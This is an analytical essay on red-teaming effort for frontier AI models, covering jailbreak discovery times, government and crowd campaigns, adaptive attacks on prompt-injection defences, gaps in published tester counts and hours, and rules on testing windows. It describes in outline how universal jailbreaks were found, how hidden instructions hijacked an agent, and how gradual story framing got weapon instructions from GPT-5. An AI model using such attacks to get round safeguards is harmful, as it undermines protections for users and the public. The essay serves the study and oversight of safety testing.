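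Other comparisons by the institute show differences nearly as large among models of the same period. Davies (2025), a member of its red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak for biological misuse, while others took about five hours. The time also varied within a single model, from about five hours for biological misuse to ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies called the measure "pretty rough" and said the team was working on better ones.

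Davies says the gains have come mainly from companies' investment in particular safeguards, since smarter models have been only slightly harder to attack. The time testers need to get past the safeguards on a company's most heavily defended subject is therefore a poor guide to its other subjects, where the same testers might need only minutes.

In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking with GPT-5.5, which also worked on tasks in which the model acts over many steps, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking with GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the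 reported attacks, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

The change from ten minutes to seven hours to six hours does not necessarily mean that progress stopped, because the seven-hour result was for biology and the six-hour result was for hacking. The institute says that misuse is easier to guard against when the same help has few legitimate uses. Security professionals need much of the same help from a model as criminals do, so filters for hacking can't be as strict as filters for biological weapons. Six hours of resistance on hacking may therefore be a greater achievement than seven hours on biology.

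Attackers have improved as well. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Better tools let testers do more in the same number of hours, so safeguards may have become stronger even if the time needed to break them has not changed. An unchanged time can also understate the danger once less skilled people can get the tools.

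### Government testers at OpenAI

The institute's 2025 work with OpenAI shows what testers can do with months instead of days. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. The institute reported weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked the new version.

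Its testers had much more access than ordinary users. They could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, study OpenAI's internal policies, use versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and switch off individual protections to test the rest. OpenAI also suspended its system for banning accounts. An outsider would have needed many more hours to find the same weaknesses, and might not have found them at all.

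Towards the end of this period, getting past all the safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The institute concluded that OpenAI would probably detect and eventually ban a real attacker who tried to develop such a method. A short test of the first version could have found jailbreaks but not shown whether the repairs held. OpenAI also reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three other campaigns on its biological safeguards, but it doesn't match those hours with findings.

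The American institute, CAISI, worked with OpenAI in July on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and web browser for its user. CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product. It found two security flaws that it first judged useless to an attacker because other protections would block an attack.

After further analysis, CAISI combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through its instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

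If CAISI had stopped after its first assessment, it would have reported two apparently harmless bugs. Further work turned them into a serious vulnerability but uncovered no third flaw, so a discovery curve would not show the change. Repairing a flaw can also be much quicker than discovering it, as it was here, although fixing software is easier than retraining a model.

### What crowds found

Public contests offer more people and attempts than any private campaign. Gray Swan and the UK institute ran the largest such contest at the time, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked AI agents that used simulated tools and had rules to follow. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, for prizes worth $171,800. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29. Every model broke its rules on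 every behaviour the contest targeted.

Attacks using instructions hidden in documents or web pages succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat.

The main finding was that most agents fail within 10 to 100 attempts per behaviour. This measures how quickly they fail against known attacks, not how long people needed to find new ones. The organisers selected 4,700 strong attacks from the contest and replayed them. With one attempt per behaviour, models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and with ten, most failed on nearly all. Finding those attacks had taken a month and 1.8 million attempts. Once attackers have a stock of working methods, even a new model may fail quickly, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did although they had not been in the contest.

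Attackers also seem to have learned during the month. OpenAI's o3 joined the contest late, and the organisers warn that this might have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. By then participants had practised on other models for weeks, and successful attacks often carried over between models. An hour of testing in the fourth week was probably more productive than one in the first, so four separate week-long campaigns with new people each time might have found less.

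Gray Swan has since made its prompt injection contest a recurring event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds from late 2025 to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty against working agent products. Repeated rounds let experienced attackers return when new models and defences appear.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used people and programs to attack 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, usually using fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A fixed set of attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against one model trained to resist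 hidden instructions, but an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search program attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 attempts per scenario, and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts.

The comparison favours people because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario independently, and one success was enough, while the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped the program more than longer runs.

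A plateau in an automated search can also end suddenly. Another of their programs, which learned from its results, at first scored poorly against a defence that checks whether a hidden test instruction still works. Partway through training, it found a few attacks that partly succeeded and quickly refined them into one that broke the defence. Against other defences, its scores rose gradually.

### When extra time pays

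These campaigns differ too much for their hours to be plotted on one curve. The institute's specialists needed seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, while 183 bounty participants found none in 4,720 hours, but the specialists had more skill and better access, and attacked a different system. The bounty paid about $95,000, or $20 for each estimated hour, and the demonstration paid $55,000, or $15 an hour. Sharma and colleagues note that participants could collect their reward once their answers had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack. The standard for success ranged from one forbidden action by an agent to detailed answers to every question.

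Even so, in both the contests and the automated searches, more attempts with the same method soon brought little gain. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the search program had usually reached that point within 200 attempts. Extra days therefore help testers little if they only repeat a method.

Extra time is more useful to skilled people who are developing a new attack. Finding a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions took 27 hours on average (about three and a half eight-hour days) against Anthropic's separate filters, and 100 hours (twelve and a half days) against the filter that reads question and answer together. At that pace, a single tester would have found neither jailbreak in three days. In two weeks, the length of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the tester might have found the first but not the second.

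Adding testers helps, but it doesn't fully replace time. Twelve people could put in 100 hours in a little over a working day, but each would have only started on a line of attack that took one person 100 hours to complete. They could share ideas, and automated tools would speed up some steps, but it is unknown how much this would shorten the work, because none of these campaigns compared a small team working for weeks with a large one working for days.

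The reported discovery times probably understate how long a test should last, because they come only from people who succeeded. Someone who would have needed 200 hours but gave up after 60 is counted in the total hours but not in the average discovery time. A campaign deadline also excludes slow discoveries, so the average can't show what a longer campaign would have found.

Some of the most serious findings came late. The public demonstration's only universal jailbreak came in its last two days, and CAISI found a dangerous combination of flaws after it had dismissed them individually. These cases fit the unnamed tester's claim that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities surfaced only after two months. But there are few of them, and people remember and publish striking late discoveries more readily than months that turned up nothing. Participants in the two-month bounty, by contrast, never found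 the universal jailbreak they were looking for.

Late findings may also be more severe because of how the work is organised. In Anthropic's demonstration, participants had to pass seven levels before attempting the eighth, so complete success could only follow partial success. Red teams often work in a similar order, first getting single harmful answers and then trying to make a method reliable across a whole subject. If late findings are more severe for this reason, ending a campaign early removes the stage in which testers turn small weaknesses into serious ones. Developers could check this by publishing the date and severity of each finding along with the total hours, but the public demonstration is the only one of these campaigns for which even the days of success were published.

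## What published numbers of testers and hours tell a reader

Anthropic published the hours, attempts and findings of its bounties together, so outsiders could work out how hard its filters were to break. Most system cards give only a number of testers, sometimes a total of hours, and a general statement about the results.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) mentions more than 50 experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, who tried to make the model misbehave. A year later, OpenAI used over 100 testers for GPT-4o. It reported that the four phases of that campaign had 10, 30, 65 and 65 testers, which makes 170 places in total. If the campaign had about 105 testers, 65 of those places went to people who had already worked on an earlier phase.

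The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, reports more than 400 outside testers and experts and more than 9,000 hours of work in total. The 400 may or may not include the 70 or more people from Microsoft's AI Red Team.

Some of the numbers in OpenAI's documents count people whose job was not to attack the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 early-access partners, who gave feedback on real uses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mentions more than 170 mental health experts, who helped ChatGPT recognise distress and respond with care. To prepare for future biological risks, OpenAI also held a two-day workshop where 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders discussed threats and ways to test for them.

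| Model or test | People | Hours | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Over 50 | – | Attacked the model |
| GPT-4o | Over 100 | – | Attacked it in four phases |
| o3-mini | – | – | Compared its answers with those of two other models; attacked it in a public contest |
| Anthropic's classifier bounty | 183 active | About 4,720 | Searched for a universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5 | Over 400 | Over 9,000 | Took part in all of OpenAI's red-teaming campaigns |
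| GPT-5 (Microsoft) | Over 70 | – | Attacked several checkpoints |
| ChatGPT update, October 2025 | Over 170 | – | Advised on replies to people in distress |
| GPT-5.5 | Nearly 200 partners | – | Gave feedback on ordinary use |
| Claude Fable 5 bounty | – | Over 1,000 | Searched for jailbreaks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four firms | – | Attacked the model and its safeguards |

### Two totals for GPT-5

According to SC World's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, an OpenAI spokesperson put the internal and external red teaming described in the GPT-5 system card at about 5,000 hours. The total in the card is nearly twice that and covers only external testers.

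The smaller figure most likely covers only biology. OpenAI has elsewhere reported more than 5,000 hours for three campaigns on its biological safeguards, so the spokesperson may have given that total, or the reporter may have mistaken it for the overall figure. If those hours are also part of the 9,000, testers spent more than half of their time on biology and the remaining 4,000 hours or so on everything else, including violent attack planning and prompt injection.

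The larger total averages 22.5 hours per person, a little under three working days, but individual testers may have worked very different amounts. If 50 specialists had spent 100 hours each, the other 350 people would have averaged about 11 hours.

SC World reported that at least three groups of security researchers said they had jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release. One got instructions for making an improvised incendiary weapon after three messages, and another needed four. Both led the model towards the subject gradually, through a story or a series of historical questions.

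These results are consistent with both totals. Instructions of that kind are much easier to find elsewhere than help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI put its strongest safeguards on biology. OpenAI's testers may have found the same weakness, and the company may have judged it tolerable. A reader who knows only that the testing took 5,000 or 9,000 hours can't tell whether OpenAI already knew about the researchers' attacks.

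### Two invented campaigns

Suppose a developer runs two campaigns on the same model. One has 100 people working 5 hours each, or 500 hours in all. The other has 20 people working 100 hours each, or 2,000 hours. Suppose also that the model has 80 weaknesses:

- 20 give way to well-known tricks. Every tester finds them in the first two hours, while learning to use the interface.
- 50 belong to 25 fields or languages, two in each. Only a tester from the right field can find them, and three hours of searching gives that tester an even chance of finding each one.
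- 10 need a long attack. A tester takes 40 hours to develop one idea for such an attack, and one idea in five works.

Testers in the short campaign have three hours left for their own fields after the well-known tricks. Those in the long campaign spend 18 hours on their fields and 80 hours on two long ideas. The results depend on where the testers come from:

| | 100 people, 25 fields | 100 people, 5 fields | 20 people, 5 fields | 20 people, 20 fields |
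|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Found with well-known tricks | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Found with knowledge of a field | 47 | 10 | 10 | 39 |
| Found with a long attack | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 67 | 30 | 36 | 65 |

With four testers from each field, the chance that all four miss a weakness is one in 16, so the diverse short campaign finds about 47 of the 50. In the long campaign, the 20 testers develop 40 long ideas, and about eight work. Some of those eight lead to the same weakness, so the campaign finds about six different weaknesses.

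A group of 100 testers can therefore produce 67 findings or 30. The lower figure is for a group with 20 people from each of five fields, most of whom repeat each other's work. Even the diverse group uses 200 of its 500 hours on the 20 easy weaknesses, compared with 40 of 2,000 hours in the long campaign.

The diverse short campaign takes the fewest hours per finding, about 7.5, compared with about 31 for the 20 people from 20 fields. But however many people join, the short campaign can't find any of the ten weaknesses that need a long attack, because no tester has 40 hours. If those ten include the universal jailbreaks, the short campaign's 67 findings are falsely reassuring.

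The example assumes that one person has to develop a long attack from start to finish. If testers could hand over good notes, a large team might complete some of these attacks in shifts. Even so, if developers published only the number of testers, the campaign with 100 testers would look more thorough than the one with 20, even though it can't reach the worst weaknesses.

### The case for counting people

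New testers find new problems, and some of the evidence for this comes from ordinary software. In *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied bug bounty programmes and found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. They explain this with an older theory that everyone who examines software brings a particular mix of skills and habits, which exposes some bugs and leaves others hidden. A company that wants more findings should therefore keep recruiting new researchers.

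Similarly, in the AI red-teaming contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, participants together succeeded in every scenario, but no single participant succeeded in all of them.

A chatbot can fail in more ways than most software, and some failures appear only in one language or profession. The testers of GPT-4o said they had expertise in 26 areas, including child safety, law and steganography (hiding messages inside other material). A security engineer working alone for a year would probably not notice that the model gives dangerous advice to a nurse, or insults people in a dialect the engineer can't read.

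OpenAI's 100 testers covered 26 areas and 45 languages, which comes to about four testers per area and two per language, unless each tester covered several, as most probably did. One or two speakers could find that the model had a problem in a given language, but they had little chance of finding all the problems there. The number of areas and languages is better evidence of breadth than the number of testers, and neither is evidence of depth.

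The bounty evidence is also limited because researchers choose when to stop. Maillart and colleagues found that they have strong incentives to move to newly launched programmes, where the easy bugs are still available. A researcher may therefore find fewer bugs over time because the rewards are better elsewhere, which is not a reason for a salaried red-teamer to stop. One of Anthropic's participants needed 100 hours to develop a single jailbreak, which suggests that some people are still productive long after most bounty hunters would have left.

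In OpenAI's paper on external red teaming, Ahmad and colleagues recommend choosing testers to suit the questions a campaign has to answer. They also expect testers to need more knowledge to judge answers as models become more capable. A generalist can recognise an insult but can't tell whether a protocol for growing a virus would work. The number of suitable testers in a field may therefore shrink even as the total number of testers grows.

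### When hours mislead

A total of person-hours avoids the main fault of a headcount, but it counts every hour equally, whoever works it. A developer could therefore raise its total cheaply by hiring inexperienced people. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, among other tasks, and a total that combined their hours with specialists' hours would be hard to interpret.

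The hours may also be estimates, as were the 4,720 in Anthropic's bounty. That total averages about 26 hours for each of the 183 active participants, but fewer than 12 for each of the 405 people Anthropic invited. To interpret an average, a reader needs to know which group the developer counted.

Some red-teaming hours go to work other than attacking the model. When outsiders tested o3-mini, they saw answers from three unnamed models side by side and rated how safe each answer was. Other testers and a data-labelling company rated the same conversations (OpenAI, 2025, o3-mini system card). Testers judging their own conversations rated o3-mini safer than GPT-4o in 73% of comparisons, and other testers did so in 83%. The additional ratings made the result more reliable, but including the raters' hours in the total would overstate the time spent looking for weaknesses.

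When AI models do much of the testing, the hours that people worked no longer show how much testing was done. In OpenAI's browser test of GPT-6 Astra, the experts supervised only for safety and to confirm results, and the model could run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. If all 64 had worked throughout the 41 hours that the attack took, they would have put in about 2,600 hours of machine work, while the experts could have supervised the whole test in a few dozen hours.

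The same problem affects outside testers. OpenAI notes that the four firms that attacked Astra combined human expertise with automated testing. An hour in which a specialist directs a hundred automated searches would count the same toward the total as an hour of typing prompts by hand.

### What the totals leave out

The subjects testers cover matter as much as the size of the campaign. For o3-mini, OpenAI gave no headcount or hours but did give the share of testers' conversations on various subjects. Bioterrorism made up 14.2%, hacking 13.8%, weapon creation 8.5% and hate speech 2.5%. If a developer published the total number of conversations as well as the shares, readers could work out how many covered each subject and see which had received almost no attention. The eight categories OpenAI named cover 62.5% of the conversations, so readers can't tell what the rest were about.

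The meaning of testers' hours also depends on which version of the model they attacked. OpenAI said its red teamers used a near-final checkpoint of o3-mini, and that the released model included small later improvements. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outside testers versions with training against harmful answers, versions without it, or both. Hours spent on a version without that training don't measure how hard the refusals are to get past, so a total that combines both kinds of hours is meaningless.

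Testers may attack a model with its surrounding filters on or off. OpenAI ran its standard jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the product's safeguards, to measure the model alone. A weakness found this way may be harmless in the product, where the filters can block it. A model that resists attacks in the product may depend heavily on those filters.

Changing the definition of a successful attack can reverse a comparison between models. In the Gray Swan contest that the first section described, o1 looked weaker than GPT-4o, because attacks succeeded about 6% of the time against o1 and 3.5% against GPT-4o. In the contest that included o3-mini, from 4 January 2025, o1 looked stronger, with rates of 1.9% for o1 and 4.0% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had changed the test for success, so that an answer had to trigger its content filter and also pass a second check, for example for complete and actionable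 instructions. The subjects and the way of averaging may have differed too. Readers could not see these changes in a system card that gave only the number of contestants.

Human testers and an automatic test also disagreed about whether deep research was safer than o3-mini. The testers asked several models for risky advice, such as help planning an attack, and ranked the answers by safety. They rated o3-mini safer than deep research in about 55% of comparisons. OpenAI then turned the conversations into an automatic test, in which deep research gave safe answers 67% of the time and o3-mini 61%. The gap in the rankings was small, and the two methods measure different things, so neither result is necessarily wrong.

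The same system card describes a problem found in testing and OpenAI's response to it, which is more useful to a reader than a count of testers. An outside tester used deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI then updated some of its policies and safety data and trained the model further to refuse such requests. The company gave no headcount for the campaign.

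Developers rarely report how many distinct weaknesses a campaign found, how serious they were, or whether the testers tried again after a fix. A count of distinct weaknesses would depend on how the team sorted its findings. In the earlier example, the same 400 successful attacks could be sorted into 30 types or 150. But if a developer published its sorting rule and a count for each level of severity, readers could compare the findings with the testing effort.

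### Why developers publish totals

A developer risks little by publishing a total, because it reveals no weakness and a larger number suggests more care. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it described its safeguard testing as "more intensive than for any earlier release" and cited over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks as support. The figure shows that OpenAI spent a lot on testing, but whether the money was well spent depends on the quality of the attacking programs and on what they found.

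Publishing totals also discourages efficiency. Better attack programs need fewer GPU-hours for the same search, so a developer that wants its total to look large has a reason to keep running weaker programs for longer.

Nobody outside the company can check how many hours its testers spent. If OpenAI had spent 6,000 hours on GPT-5 and published 9,000, no experiment on the model would reveal it. Outsiders can check a claim about a particular weakness by trying the attack, so a developer that claims to have fixed one risks being proved wrong. I give published totals a little weight as signs of commitment and almost none as evidence of safety.

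Developers have a good reason to keep some findings private, because a detailed account of a jailbreak helps attackers. OpenAI's public description of Astra's safeguards, for example, summarises an internal report that includes such details. This risk justifies leaving out the methods, but not the number of serious weaknesses testers found or how long each took to find, because those numbers are almost useless to an attacker.

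Many companies that announce jailbreaks sell protection against them, so they have incentives too. SPLX, one of the firms that attacked GPT-5, tried more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored the model 2.4% for security. With basic safety instructions added, the score rose to 43.4%. Readers can't learn much from either percentage without knowing which scenarios the firm chose and what it counted as a failure.

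A total of testers or hours is much more useful when the developer also publishes the number of findings, even if it is zero. Dividing three by the number of failed attempts gives an upper limit on the success rate, and the same rule works for hours without a finding. XOOMAR, a technology blog, reported that Anthropic's outside bounty on Claude Fable 5 spanned more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. If these are person-hours, the upper limit is about one universal jailbreak per 333 hours, at 95% confidence, for people like the participants using similar methods.

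That limit is weak. The public demonstration of Anthropic's earlier classifiers produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If Fable 5 had been just as easy to break, a 1,000-hour bounty would still have found no universal jailbreak about three times out of four. "Spanning" 1,000 hours could also mean that the bounty was open for about six weeks, in which case nobody outside Anthropic knows how much work went into it.

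### Inconsistent practice and reporting templates

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined AI companies' red-teaming exercises and the research literature, and found little consistency. Organisations differed in what they wanted to learn, which version of a system they tested, who the testers were and what resources they had, and what they reported or changed afterwards. The researchers argued that red teaming is valuable, but that presenting it as a solution to every safety problem comes close to security theatre. They proposed questions for organisations to answer before, during and after an exercise.

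Some practices have improved since then. OpenAI published total testing hours for GPT-5. For GPT-6 Astra, it explained what access the four firms had and what a jailbreak had to achieve to count. Anthropic now judges jailbreaks by severity, and reported finding no evidence of a critical one for Fable 5.1.

But the standards for a successful jailbreak still differ. Testers in Anthropic's bounty on Fable 5 found no "universal" jailbreak, Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 found no "critical severity" one, and the firms testing GPT-6 Astra found none that met OpenAI's criteria. A reader can't use these results to rank the three models, because an attack that didn't meet one standard might have met another.

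STREAM, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is the best-known reporting template for tests of dangerous abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The template sets out what a developer should disclose about a test, including how the test relates to a real threat, how the developer graded the answers and tried to get the model's best performance, and how the results affected the developer's conclusions. It comes with a three-page form.

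STREAM was written first for chemistry and biology benchmarks, which a developer can describe completely because they have a fixed list of questions. A red-teaming campaign has no such list, and a template for one would need extra entries for hours, attempts, access, and findings by severity. Developers could pad the hours with testing that adds little, split one weakness into five findings to appear diligent, or merge five into one to make the model look safer. These distortions would be easier to notice if the template required both effort and findings, along with the rule used to group findings.

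### Questions to ask of a published figure

The right-hand column of the table applies seven questions to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, particularly its account of the four private firms that tested the model.

| Question | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Who is in the count, and did they attack the model? | Four firms that specialise in red teaming did. OpenAI gives no number of people. |
| How long did each person work, and how much did machines do? | No hours for the firms, which used both people and automated tools. The 200,000 GPU-hours cover part of OpenAI's own search. |
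| How many attempts did they make, and on which subjects? | No number of attempts. OpenAI explains how it scored hacking jailbreaks, but gives less detail for biology. |
| Which version did they attack, and were the safeguards on? | The safeguards were on, and the firms could see which layer had blocked them. OpenAI does not identify the checkpoint. |
| What counted as a finding? | A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI blocks and leave the model able to do the task well. |
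| How many distinct findings were there, and how serious? | None from the firms that met the standard, with no count of lesser ones. OpenAI's own searches found more jailbreaks, but it does not give the number. |
| Did the developer fix them, and did testers try again? | OpenAI added safeguards against the jailbreaks it had found itself and is still testing them. |

OpenAI explains access and what counted as a finding fairly well, but says almost nothing about effort. Another outside test in the same card, by SecureBio, has fuller results. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. A reader can see from these results, without knowing how many people worked on the test, that Astra blocks more dangerous requests and also more harmless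 ones.

The most useful addition to the firms' result would be the number of hours they worked. If they found nothing in 300 total hours, testers like them might still find a qualifying jailbreak as often as every 100 hours. If they found nothing in 9,000 hours, the limit would be one every 3,000 hours, and most attackers would give up long before that.

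## Rules and proposals on the length of testing

No law in the European Union or the United States guarantees outside testers a set number of days with a new model. The closest thing to a rule is a period of 20 business days, or about four weeks, which appears in a European code of practice and in a standard that testing organisations wrote for themselves. The US government also has a figure, 30 days, but it is a maximum.

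### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act obliges companies to evaluate their most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk", and to reduce the dangers they find. Independent experts prepared *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 to give companies one way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

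Under an appendix on the teams that run the tests, companies that sign the Code promise to give those teams enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their evaluations. How much time is appropriate depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. As an example, the appendix gives "at least 20 business days" for most systemic risks and most testing methods. The promise covers a developer's own teams, and another passage extends it to outside evaluators.

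Because the figure is an example, a developer could argue that a quick rerun of an old test needs less time. The phrase "at least" implies that a new or unusually slow test may need more. Charnock and colleagues read the passage more strictly, as requiring a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. On either reading, a developer would struggle to justify giving three days to a tester who has to design new experiments.

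The Code is voluntary. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the 20-day figure. Meta is not on the list. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the AI Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

Signatories may do without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that already counts as a safe reference. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that add no material risk. Nothing known about the new model's design may suggest a material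 increase in risk.

Developers make this comparison separately for each risk. A model can be a big step forward in hacking, as GPT-6 Astra was, but only a small one in persuasion.

In the other situation, the developer has looked early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days, a period unrelated to the length of testing. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

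Besides time, signatories promise testers enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Signatories may adjust rate limits, among other settings, to bring out a model's full abilities, and their efforts to do so should at least match those of the people likely to misuse it. That standard is demanding, because even in four weeks at 60 requests a minute, a tester's script would send only about a thirtieth as many requests as the attacker with ten accounts in the earlier example.

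### Whether the releases of 2026 met the figure

None of the outside testing windows that developers have published for 2026 comes close to 20 business days. UK AISI had three business days with Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio had eight calendar days with GPT-5.5, of which at most six were business days. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code.

GPT-5 came closest, in the summer of 2025. METR received a first checkpoint of the model on the day the Commission published the Code, 20 business days before OpenAI released GPT-5, and reported its preliminary results after 17 business days. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no developer appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

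The short windows don't prove that a company broke its promise. Other outside testers may have had more time that wasn't made public, and a developer's own teams may have had the 20 days. A developer might also argue that it needed less time because it reused tests. That argument is weakest for Apollo Research's work on Opus 4.6, which required new experiments.

The European AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, should be able to find out more than the public. Signatories send it a report on each model, which has to describe the access and other resources that internal and outside evaluators received. They may send the full report up to 15 business days after release if the Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they provide an interim report at once. The interim report has to justify the release but doesn't have to describe the testers' resources, so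 the Office may not learn how long testers had until three weeks after release.

### AEF-1, the testers' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, published AEF-1 in 2025 as a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to AEF-1, as quoted by Chen, "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to carry out the stages of an evaluation of "substantially novel systems".

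The 20 days in the Code apply to most risks and methods, whether the model is a big advance or a modest one, unless the developer can use one of the exceptions. The 20 days in AEF-1 apply to substantially new systems, so a tester returning to a familiar model, such as an upgrade of one it examined three months earlier, could follow AEF-1 with a shorter window.

AEF-1 also depends on testers to apply it. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, publishes how long it had access for each assessment and, if its resources were insufficient, how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. It could therefore test GPT-5.5 for eight days and still follow the standard, as long as it disclosed any effect on its conclusions. Only the developer can extend a tester's access. SecureBio lets developers see a report before publication so that they can point out confidential business information,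 but they can't remove unfavourable findings.

A standard for single evaluations also assumes that the tester already has access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any models. Singapore and the UK led the testing. More time would not have helped a team in that position unless it also had compute and access to the models.

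Adan and colleagues also write that testers who depend on companies for access are under pressure to avoid findings that might lead companies to deny them access in future. The same dependence gives testers a reason to accept a short testing window without complaint. If every tester were entitled to the same minimum testing time, nobody would have to ask for it as a favour.

### The American order of June 2026

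Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, sets up a procedure for giving the government early access to some AI models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, an analysis for the law firm Skadden. Government agencies had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model more widely. The wider release starts with a limited group of trusted partners, whom the developer selects with the government.

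Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to require licensing or approval of new models. Levi and colleagues still expect some pressure to take part, because companies that don't may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

The American and European figures are almost the same length, since any 30 consecutive days contain between 20 and 22 weekdays. But the European figure is a minimum, meant to stop developers from giving testers too little time, and the American one is a maximum, which stops the government from holding up a release for too long. The American limit would allow a review of one afternoon but not one of 40 days, even if officials still had more to learn. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days, which is longer than the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2.

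The order is also narrower. It would give the government no window for a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerously good at biology, though CAISI could still test that model by agreement with the developer.

| | EU Code of Practice | AEF-1 | Executive Order 14409 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | Up to 30 days | None |
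| Who gets the time | The developer's teams and outside evaluators | Outside evaluators | The US government | – |
| What it applies to | Most systemic risks and test methods | Substantially novel systems | Models with advanced hacking ability | – |
| Force | Voluntary, a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Testers adopt it themselves | Voluntary | Binding law on reporting |

The agencies reportedly finished a framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell when the 30 days begin or how many of them the government uses. In September, US officials reportedly asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until the American review was over. If developers comply and keep to their planned release dates, each day of American testing leaves UK AISI one day less. The request might help explain why UK AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although Anthropic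 had also just paused some outside hacking tests. The request did not end British testing altogether, since OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 included findings from UK AISI.

Later that month the White House and leading AI companies signed an accord of voluntary commitments. Six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline does not set how long the auditors will have with a model. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist.

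### California's SB 53

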